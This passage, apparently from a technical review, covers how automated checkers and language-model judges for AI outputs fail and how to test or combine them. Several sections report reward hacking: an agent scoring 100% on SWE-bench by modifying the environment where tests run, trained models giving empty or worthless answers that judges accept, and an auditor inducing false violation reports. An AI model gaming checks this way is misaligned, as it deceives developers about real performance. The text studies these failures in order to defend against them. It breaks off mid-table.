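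A checker can also fail when the agent interferes with it. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving a single task. It worked because the official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify and relied on the output. Running the tests somewhere the agent can't reach would have prevented this, but better tests would not have.

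### Testing a checker before use

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to checkers in five steps:

1. Write a set of tasks with known answers.
2. Generate responses to them by making systematic changes, and label each response as right or wrong.
3. Run every response through both the checker under test and a stricter reference checker.
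4. Record each pair of verdicts.
5. Count the errors and examine the responses that the checker under test accepts and the stricter one rejects.

Ray tried this on checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs. The table shows how many wrong responses they accepted, averaged over ten rounds.

| Type of response | Buggy checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to mathematics problems | 83% | 0% |
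| Requests to use a software tool | 87% | 0% |
| Short programs | 56% | 0% |

Ray inserted the bugs, so these figures show how much damage ordinary bugs can do, but not how common they are. The strict checkers' perfect scores apply only to the generated cases.

Ray also tested existing tools. One mathematics checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 were of the same type, and they counted as wrong because Ray's specification was stricter about how to present the final answer, so this is as much a disagreement about the specification as a bug. A stricter tool accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct responses, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray notes that a checker that is too strict may reject valid answers in other formats.

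Another tool accepted none of 80 wrong requests to use software, but only because it could not read any of them. A test set of only wrong answers can't distinguish such a tool from a perfect checker. Checkers written by language models often have this problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case.

Fuzzing suits formal objectives particularly well because test cases with known answers are easy to generate. For example, an equilibrium checker for the prisoner's dilemma should reject an outcome if either player has a move with a *higher* payoff than their current one. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes "at least as high" instead. The loop also tests the player's current move, which always meets that condition, so the program rejects every outcome. Testing it on one known equilibrium exposes the bug.

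The same mistake is harder to find if the loop skips the current move, because it then affects the verdict only when another move has exactly the same payoff as the current one. That never happens in the prisoner's dilemma, so the program passes every test on that game but wrongly rejects equilibria in games with ties. A fuzzer that fills payoff tables with random whole numbers from 1 to 5 would produce many ties and soon expose the error.

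Before trusting a benchmark's official checker, Zhang and colleagues made sure that it accepted the reference solution, accepted some attempts and rejected others, and gave the same verdicts three times. On some benchmarks they also deleted individual checks from the checker to see whether any verdict on their test cases changed. If none did, the test cases couldn't show whether that check worked.

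Fuzzing can't find a missing rule if the labels and the reference checker also omit it. Someone who knows what the task is for has to notice the omission.

### When nobody has written the preferences down

A program can check whether a deal is Pareto optimal only if it has a record of what each party wants, and most real negotiations have no such record. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) instead let the parties judge a proposed improvement themselves. In their experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one of two groups, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for three minutes and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

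The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement. People have less reason to hide their interests once they have a deal. A buyer who needs the domain urgently would hide the urgency while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely admit that, and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too.

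Both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%), only one side did in 9, and neither did in 1. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. Most changes were to other terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer, which only 12 of the original deals had mentioned.

If both people accept only deals they like at least as much as the original, and at least one of them prefers the new deal, then a new deal they both accept Pareto dominates the original. Their acceptance therefore shows, without a table of preferences, that the original deal was not Pareto optimal. Yang and Nyarko conclude that the language model routinely found such improvements.

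That conclusion depends on what acceptance means. The researchers told participants in this group that an AI system would look for "win-win improvements", which may have made them more willing to agree. Some may have accepted terms they didn't care about, and if neither side cares, nobody is better off. Participants in this group were more satisfied with their final deal than those in the other group (5.64 versus 4.90 on a seven-point scale), but the other group had no similar conversation after negotiating. The experiment also had no scored payoffs to compare with people's choices, and nobody carried out the deals.

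Some evidence suggests that participants weren't agreeing to everything. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a position on it wanted it. A future experiment could test this directly by giving some pairs proposals with worthless terms and measuring how many they accept.

Even if every accepted proposal was a real improvement, this doesn't show that any of the new deals is Pareto optimal, because the pairs might have accepted a second proposal too. The 10 pairs that turned down the proposal may also have had room to improve, since they rejected only one alternative.

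Writing the preferences down doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yang and Nyarko describe earlier negotiation software that asked people to score the possible terms in advance, then used those scores to calculate improvements to their deal. In a 1997 study, 14 pairs with inefficient deals reached the improvement stage, but only 3 improved their deal. In a 2016 study, 21 of 163 pairs did. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 87%, because the older systems required people to reopen the negotiation. But participants in the 1997 study said their preferences had changed as they negotiated, which made the suggested deals unattractive. The software could therefore calculate correctly from the recorded scores and still suggest a deal that people no longer wanted.

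## What happens when an agent is trained to satisfy the checker?

The error rates in the earlier sections come from fixed sets of cases, such as 1,050 matchings or 500 plans. They may be a poor guide to how a checker performs once developers use it to train an agent. Reinforcement learning makes the agent produce more of the kinds of attempt that the checker scores well. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts an odd kind of answer that makes up one in a thousand attempts. A test set of 500 attempts will probably contain none. But training rewards the answer whenever it appears, so it can spread until it makes up most of the model's output. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while performance on the real task stalls or falls. The checker's error can be a misjudgment by a language model judge or a bug in a program.

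### Random and systematic errors

The simplest model of an imperfect reward uses the two error rates from earlier, the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r*. The checker pays 1 for an attempt it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, so a correct attempt earns 1 − *r* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the average reward as

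*a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*c*,

where *c* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Training compares each attempt with others on the same problem, so the constant *a* cancels out. That leaves *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*, the difference between what correct and wrong attempts earn.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers. As long as *J* is positive, the checker's errors mainly slow learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. The theory doesn't always hold, though, since another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

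In this model, errors are random, meaning that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong attempt. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the attempt, such as its format. Suppose 20% of an agent's schedules are correct, 79% contain an ordinary mistake and 1% are blank. Two checkers each reject 20% of correct schedules. The first makes random errors and accepts 10% of wrong schedules of either kind. The second catches every ordinary mistake but accepts every blank schedule, because a blank schedule has no clashes. At the start, the second checker is more accurate, at 95% compared with 88%.

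Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of schedule by one plus its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Round | Correct, perfect checker | Correct, random errors | Correct, systematic error | Accepted, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 75% | 77% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 97% | 87% | 82% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 86% |
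| 40 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 95% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 99% |

Random errors delay the agent by a few rounds. With the systematic error, the agent improves at first and then gets worse, while its reward keeps rising. This happens because *a* rises during training, even though the checker stays the same. At the start, only one wrong schedule in 80 is blank, so *a* is about 1% and *J* is 0.79. As the agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes, blanks make up a larger share of the wrong schedules. By round 9, *a* has passed 80%, *J* is negative and the share of correct schedules starts to fall.

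The false rejections also matter, because if the checker accepted every correct schedule, blanks would have no advantage over them and would end up as only about 5% of the total.

Gupta and Joshi report the same kinds of outcome in controlled experiments on arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword, the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When the keyword worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In the example above, the agent would also stop producing blank schedules if the checker accepted only half of them, because correct schedules would then receive more reward.

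### Rules and language models as checkers in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of checker on fixed data and then in training. Each checker had to decide whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators (a kappa of 0.93).

The first test used three rule-based programs to check answers from a strong model with 32 billion parameters. About 99% or more of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they also rejected many correct answers. The simplest program, which mostly compares strings of text, accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and the other two accepted 92% to 93%. A typical false rejection was an answer of 45° where the answer key had π/4. On a dataset of general science questions, the three programs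 accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

The rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems whose answers were more complicated. This compared different models, not stages of one model's training, but a model that improves during training should run into the same problem.

Huang and colleagues then added a language model to re-check the answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning a small model for this job raised its recall on those answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

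The next step was to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, against each checker. The table shows its scores after training on three datasets. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science scores come from GPQA-Diamond. General-Verifier is another small language model trained to check answers.

| Checker used in training | Mathematics, DeepScaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | Science |
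|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding a small language model helped, but fine-tuning it did not. Before fine-tuning, the model led to a score of 57.3 on the first dataset. With the fine-tuned version, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to give meaningless or almost empty answers that the checker accepted. The table understates the damage because it shows the best checkpoint from each run, not the last.

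Another checker, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. In a training run with a version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to steer the verdict. That would be a disadvantage of verbal checking, but the evidence is a single run, and General-Verifier showed no sign of exploitation in training even though it reasons in writing.

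### Why the more accurate judge can be the easier one to exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the same fine-tuned model, its original version and five other judges. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned model was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. But of the 14 kinds of worthless answer tested, the fine-tuned model accepted two more than 60% of the time, while the original accepted the same two 13% and 37% of the time. When agents were trained on hard problems, they exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

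A weakness in a judge matters only if the model being trained produces answers that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the model gives each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. With the 256 attempts they used per training step, a worthless answer that makes up 2% of attempts and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that makes up 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about one. This measure, calculated before training, correctly predicted which weakness the model would exploit first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in 6 of them.

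Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with seven others and scores it by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. A passing attempt scores about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight to pass, but only about 0.35 if seven pass. On hard problems, the only attempt that passes is often a worthless answer, which then gets the larger score.

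Lyu and colleagues had to add the worthless answers to the model's earlier training data because the model almost never gave them on its own (19 times in about 175,000 responses). Without this addition, they saw no exploitation in 300 training steps. Exploitation arose by itself in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but they trained on 8,192 attempts per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, so a rare answer had far more chances to earn a reward.

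In four runs, the researchers added a rule to block one kind of worthless answer, and each time the model learned to exploit another weakness.

### Errors that overpay and errors that underpay

The damage a bad checker does is usually hard to measure, because the reference it is compared against can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. In this task, a language model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern's attempt to email passwords to a public website.

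Each policy is an ordered list of rules about ten features of a request, such as the user's role and the destination. A program computes the decision for all 124,416 possible requests. To test whether a set of features is sufficient to explain a decision, the program fixes those features and checks whether the decision stays the same for all values of the others. The explanation is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient.

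The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal explanation, with recall, the share of a minimal explanation that the model cited. (There are small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.) For example, one trained model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its reward was

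2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

A checker that tested only whether the cited features were sufficient gave the same explanation a perfect score, because adding irrelevant features never makes an explanation insufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of degraded checker like this one and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each. Training with the exact reward raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The last column shows how far below 0.871 the model's true score was after training with each degraded checker, with two figures where there were two runs. Selection error is how often the checker prefers the worse of two explanations.

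| Degraded checker | Selection error | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only whether the cited features are sufficient | 21% | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 19% | 0.18 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 0.16 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 8% | 0.05 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19% | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 35% | 0.23 |
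| Confuses related features | 4% | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 7% | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 9% | 0.01 |

Training against the first two checkers led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The third checker gave almost every explanation full marks, so in 137 of 150 training steps the model had no difference in scores between its attempts to learn from.

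The researchers call a checker optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. Because the scores are graded, this distinction only roughly matches the one between false acceptances and false rejections. Optimistic checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after allowing for steps that taught the model nothing. This is probably because an optimistic checker rewards a bad behaviour that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour. But a pessimistic checker that misread 30% of features did as much damage as one that tested only sufficiency, with a much higher selection error.

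The figure of 2.3 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. A second implementation gave 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the sufficiency checker was also much smaller in the second implementation, between 0.02 and 0.10, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Evidence is mixed on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more damage when errors are purely random. In tests of Rad and colleagues' theory on programming tasks, a model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics in which false rejections did more damage.

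The language model judge did no measurable harm, but this is weak evidence that judges are safe to train against. There was only one run, and the judge only picked out the features that each explanation cited. A program calculated the score.

A checking program that accepts wrong answers doesn't always lead to reward hacking either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that training against weak tests for code did not increase the share of wrong programs among those that passed, even though close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs. The tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, so *J* was positive. Gupta and Joshi classify these errors as ones the model couldn't learn to exploit.

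### A judge that reported violations that weren't there

In the experiments so far, the trained model exploited a judge that accepted bad answers. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find other agents' mistakes, and the damaging error there was reporting mistakes that didn't exist. Their auditor poses as a customer, talks to a flight-booking assistant that must follow 20 policies, and earns a reward when the assistant breaks one. During training, programs checked 16 of the policies, and a language model judge helped check the other four.

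After training, two of the researchers labelled 208 cases involving those four policies and agreed on all but one. The table compares the judge's verdicts with their labels on the remaining 207.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: violation** | 38 | 121 |
| **Judge: no violation** | 4 | 44 |

The judge reported violations in 159 cases (77%), while the people found them in 42 (20%). Its precision was

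38 / (38 + 121) ≈ 24%,

so about three of every four violations it reported were false. It caught 38 of the 42 real violations (90%), but it also reported a violation in 121 of the 165 cases without one (73%). For the auditor, a reported violation counts as a success, so *J* was 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17. On average, a real violation earned only slightly more than an imaginary one.

An earlier check had not revealed the problem. When Mishra and colleagues ran the judge repeatedly on 50 conversations, it gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but the label it repeated was often wrong.

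The judge was least reliable on one of the most serious policies, which requires the assistant to get the customer's confirmation before booking, holding, changing or cancelling a flight. In the labelled cases, every violation of this policy that it reported was false. For an auditor trained with GRPO, the judge's reports of such violations rose from 133 to 302 during training. A deterministic test, which looks for one of those actions without an earlier confirmation, found no violation in any of them. In the final evaluation, the assistant made only three bookings and six holds in 50 conversations, so there was little for the auditor to find. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged.

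This didn't happen with DPO, another training method, which uses only the best and worst attempts in each group. The effect on the study's main result was small. When the researchers replaced the judge with deterministic tests, the best auditors' coverage fell from 60% to 55% of the policies, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### Held-out checks, corrected rewards and better judges

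Rewards alone can't reveal that a checker is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two situations with the same checker, one in which every answer it accepts is correct and one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the model learns the same things and the training records look identical. Therefore, no method that uses only those records can tell the two situations apart, or guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without risking the loss of correct ones.

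A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the agent is improving. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has risen, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 45% to 42%.

The remedy is to regularly test the model's latest answers with a trusted check that plays no part in the reward. GPT-4o served as that check in the mathematics experiment, and the deterministic test did so for the booking policies. For many formal objectives, a program can give the correct verdict, at least on problems small enough to solve exactly. A second language model is less reliable, because the same answers may fool both. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the judge that served as the reference.

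Moya and colleagues use such checks to adjust training so that wrongly accepted answers become less likely and correct ones more likely. Occasional checks may not be enough if the weakness is severe. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, using a perfect checker on every tenth step let a model recover from a milder weakness, but preventing collapse from a worse one required using it on every second step.

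Developers who know the error rates can also correct each reward the way they would correct an observed success rate, by subtracting *a* and dividing by 1 − *a* − *r*. With *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. Mishra and colleagues suggest a correction of this kind for their judge. With that judge's overall error rates, a reported violation would get 1.56 and a case with no reported violation would get −4.28, and such large swings would make training noisy. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all wrong answers and stay fixed. It can't fix the reports about missing confirmations, because none of those that people checked were real. According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested these corrections against errors that a model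 can learn to exploit.

Developers can also improve the judge by comparing it with human labels or training it on answers that have fooled it. In one study in the survey, this kind of training cut the average number of worthless answers that a judge accepted per run from 655 to 42, and prevented every collapse caused by such answers. But when the researchers searched for new weaknesses, they found answers that the improved judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Developers have to assume that some weaknesses remain unless only a proof can earn a reward.

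Testing a judge before training can show which of its errors are urgent. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring how often the judge prefers the worse of two answers, and whether its scores are too high or too low. Lyu and colleagues' measure also accounts for what the model being trained is likely to produce.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of settings. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. None of the experiments described here trained an agent to satisfy a judge of matchings, equilibria or Pareto optimality. In the earlier tests, judges of stable matchings were good at rejecting random matchings but often wrong about those with a single blocking pair. An agent trained against such a judge might therefore learn to produce nearly stable matchings and stop improving, because the judge would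 often give them the same reward as stable ones.

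## How can a judge and a program be combined?

To check an objective, someone has to state the criterion exactly, collect the facts about the outcome, and compute the verdict. Programs are reliable at the third step, but language models are often the only practical option for the first two, since most instructions and agreements are in prose. Designs that combine a judge and a program differ in how they divide these steps, and any guarantee covers only the steps the program performs.

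| Division of labour | What the program guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model proposes answers and a program decides | Every accepted answer meets the specification | The model may never propose a correct answer |
| A model translates prose and a program computes | The verdict follows from the translation | The translation may be wrong |
| A program checks the exact requirements and a judge checks the rest | The verdicts on the exact requirements | The judge may misread the evidence |
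| Someone supplies a certificate and a program confirms it | The certificate proves the claim | Nobody may find a certificate |

All four guarantees also assume that the specification is right and the code has no bugs.

### The model proposes and a program decides

LLM-Modulo came from the Arizona State University group that found GPT-4 unable to check its own graph colourings. A language model proposes a plan, and several programs, called critics, test it (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, *Position*, 2024). If the plan fails, the model uses their criticism to try again. If the critics are sound, meaning they never pass a faulty plan, every plan that comes out is correct, however weak the model is.

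The critics can't help if the model never proposes a correct plan. In the group's tests, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems, but only 1 of 600 when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of the ordinary problems and 2.5% of the disguised ones. The 99.8% estimate is too high because some problems are much harder than others. In the group's experiment with a sound verifier, the model solved 87% within 15 rounds.

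Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models can't verify plans at all, but GPT-5's results on short plans have since contradicted that claim. Their design doesn't depend on it, because the design's guarantee comes from the critics.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to training models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the proposal. The system then tries to prove that answer in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. If it succeeds, only the attempts that gave the proven answer earn a reward. Trying to prove just one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

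A failed proof attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the system may have mistranslated the problem or missed a proof that exists. Rewarding the most common answer anyway could reinforce a shared mistake, but if every attempt got zero, the model would learn nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues instead penalise the unproven majority answer and favour the minority answers that several attempts agree on.

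Suppose four of eight attempts answer A, two answer B, one answers C and one answers D, and the system fails to prove A. With a penalty strength of 0.2, each A gets −0.05, each B gets 0.13, and C and D get −0.03 each. GRPO then divides these rewards by their standard deviation, so each B scores about 1.7. If the system had proved A, each A would have scored only 1. Training can therefore reinforce an unchecked answer more strongly than a proven one, and if A was right, it reinforces a wrong answer.

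So the guarantee doesn't cover the fallback, and it covers the reward for proven answers only if the Lean statement matches the original problem. Even so, the trained models were about as accurate on first attempts as models trained with an answer key.

### The model translates and a program computes

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate catering contracts in prose. A separate language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, converted each contract into a fixed format with three dish prices, the quantities due in five delivery weeks, and six payments. Its instructions were to enter "null" for anything missing or ambiguous and never to guess. Code then checked the arithmetic and compared the total payments with the customer's budget.

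Of the 1,403 proposals, the code found 45 with inconsistent terms and 160 with payments above the budget, including five with both faults. The researchers also read all 159 final contracts and found that the parser had converted each one correctly. With a sample this size, the parser's true error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

These contracts were easy to parse. The agents had instructions to state every price, quantity and payment, and none of the final contracts included an optional fallback clause, such as permission to substitute one dish for another. The parser supports only four kinds of fallback clause and leaves any other kind out of the formal version. If a contract let the customer cancel with a week's notice, the program would evaluate it as if that clause didn't exist.

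The researchers knew both sides' private values, so a program could also compute the Pareto front. When prices and deliveries were certain, some of the agents' contracts were on it. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that left both sides at least as well off, on average, as they would have been without a deal. For this comparison, a language model only translated the contracts, and the program did everything else.

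*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a system that tests whether a text follows its instructions. In NSVIF, the language model also writes the checks. For example, if the instructions ask for a cheerful paragraph about education with exactly 80 words, the language model lists the three constraints and writes a formula that requires all of them. It classes the word count as logical and writes Python code to count the words. It classes the tone and topic as about meaning, so a language model judges each in a separate prompt. Z3, an SMT solver, then combines the three answers.

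The researchers compared NSVIF with other checkers on 820 texts, using GPT-4.1 for every checker. The fourth checker below splits the instructions into constraints, as NSVIF does, but judges every constraint in words.

| Checker | Violating texts accepted (of 429) | Compliant texts rejected (of 391) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 57% |
| Judge with an optimized step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 74% |
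| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 | 60 | 78% |
| Separate verbal checks, combined by Z3 | 81 | 49 | 84% |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 95% |

Separate verbal checks did about six percentage points better than the debating judge, and running code for the logical constraints added another 11 points. Much of the second gain came from constraints such as word counts, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate. The study doesn't show how much Z3 contributed, because the last two checkers both used it.

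All 23 of NSVIF's false acceptances happened because GPT-4.1 retyped the text when passing it to the checking code and changed it so that it met the constraints. This would not happen if the code read the original text directly. Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from verbal judgments of tone or topic.

NSVIF needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated a topic as a logical constraint and wrote code that searched for a keyword. With this model, NSVIF was slightly more accurate than a plain judge, at 60% compared with 54%, but neither is accurate enough to rely on. Su and colleagues conclude that NSVIF did worse than the judge because its F1 score was 37%, compared with the judge's 67%. However, the judge accepted nearly every text, and accepting all of them would give an F1 score of 65%.

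### Code settles what it can and a judge takes the rest

Some requirements have no exact definition, so they can't be translated into code. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests the language models behind telephone agents and divides the grading between a program and two judges. Suppose a caller asks a courier company to change a delivery date. The program checks that the agent used the rescheduling tool at the right point in the call, with the right tracking number. The first judge decides questions that require reading, such as whether the caller had agreed to the new date. It receives the program's findings but can't change them. The second judge rates the conversation without being told the task, so a successful date change can't raise the rating of a badly handled call.

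Both judges must cite specific messages or tool results. Code discards a judge's response if the judge cites evidence that doesn't exist or accuses the agent of breaking a rule that doesn't appear word for word in the agent's instructions. This prevents invented evidence, but a judge can still misread what it cites.

To look for misreadings, the researchers made nine pairs of calls, with the two calls in each pair differing by one fault, and had each call judged three times. The judges gave all the expected verdicts on the four pairs about the task. In the five pairs about the conversation, all 15 ratings of the faulty versions were as intended, and two of the 15 ratings of the clean versions were one point off. Five of 12 ratings of other aspects also changed, although some faults may affect more than one aspect. The researchers haven't yet compared the judges with human raters who don't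 know which model handled the call.

The judges' scores showed differences between models that tool choice did not reveal. Six of the seven models earned 82% to 89% of the available points for choosing the right tool, but their overall scores ranged from 49.5 to 73.9. Three of them had task scores within half a point of one another but conversation scores of 36, 45 and 54. One of the three, GPT-5.2, ended 460 of the 461 calls it closed without saying anything. A program can also detect these silent endings, but only after someone thinks to write a rule for them.

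Judges can help find such rules. In MTVA-Bench, the first judge may report violations that no existing criterion covers, but these reports don't affect the score. It made between 162 and 1,051 such reports per model. The researchers read 12 and agreed with all 12. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but a developer could use the reports to decide which checks to write next.

In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide the checking of an agent's run among Lean, Python and a language model. Lean checks conditions that have an exact definition, such as whether an output has the required format. Python checks conditions that Lean can't test, such as whether a web address works, and the language model judges conditions that can be stated only in words.

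The same study includes one of the few audits of translation from language into specifications. Before an agent's workflow runs, Lean4Agent also checks that earlier steps provide everything each later step needs. A language model writes the conditions for this check from the plain-language instructions. The researchers checked all 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows by hand and found 36 mistakes (2.5%). All 36 made a condition too weak, which can cause a false acceptance.

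Correcting the mistakes didn't change any workflow's verdict. But most of the mistakes concerned what a step needs before it starts, and making such a condition stricter can only turn a pass into a failure. The result therefore rests mainly on the six workflows that had passed, which are too few to show that such mistakes are harmless.

### A certificate that separate code confirms

A program can confirm a certificate without relying on whoever produced it. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) uses certificates to check optimization models written by language models against correct reference versions. Its evaluator searches for the certificates itself, and a separate program re-checks each one in exact arithmetic.

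Take the bakery's two limits again:

*L* + *C* ≤ 4 and *L* ≤ 3.

Suppose a language model adds a third rule, 2*L* + *C* ≤ 7. This rule is the sum of the two original limits, so it excludes no additional plans. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 1, which anyone can check with one addition. If the language model instead leaves out the limit on loaves, a plan for four loaves is a witness that the new version differs from the original.

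The evaluator gives separate verdicts on whether two versions allow the same solutions, rank them the same way, have the same best value, and have the same best solutions. For example, two versions can allow the same solutions while one maximizes profit and the other minimizes it. When the evaluator can't find a match between the variables in the two versions, it reports "unknown", because a failed search doesn't prove that no match exists.

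GPT-5.4 made 346 attempts, 334 of which produced a model that the evaluator could read. In 49 cases, a model ran normally but the evaluator proved that it differed from the reference in at least one respect. In 25 cases, a structural comparison had classified two versions as different, but the certificates proved that they allowed the same solutions.

An agent could also supply the certificate. For example, an agent that divides items among several people could do the difficult search for the weights described earlier and submit them. But a missing certificate doesn't prove that an allocation isn't Pareto optimal, because some Pareto optimal allocations have none.

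### FormalJudge, step by step

FormalJudge combines several of these ideas. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, illustrate it with a user who wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the trip involves a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The system checks the bookings in four steps:

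1. A language model breaks the request into atomic facts, small questions with a definite answer. Here they are whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
2. The system extracts the answers. Code reads those that are in structured data, and a language model answers the rest, seeing only the part of the record that each question needs.
3. A language model writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One rule requires the cost to be within the budget. The other covers the dates.
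4. Dafny passes the rules and facts to Z3, which computes the verdict. The cost passes, because 750 is less than 800. The dates fail, because the check-in is a day before the arrival, so the whole trip fails.

The verdict is correct, but the rule about dates is not. The user said that the hotel must start *on* the arrival day. The formula says

if there is a flight, then check-in ≥ arrival,

which accepts any later day as well. If the agent had booked the hotel from 18 March, Z3 would have approved the trip, and the traveller would have had no room for two nights. The correct formula uses "=" instead of "≥".

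Z3 would not have made an error in that case, because the later date does satisfy the formula. The paper's example can't expose the mistake, since both formulas reject a check-in on 15 March, but a test with a check-in one day after arrival would.

### What explains FormalJudge's higher scores?

The researchers tested FormalJudge on runs by seven agents. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe actions, VitaBench covers tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results when their tools fail. The table shows average accuracy over the seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge throughout.

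| Test | Plain judge | Judge with an organised record | Judge writing Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
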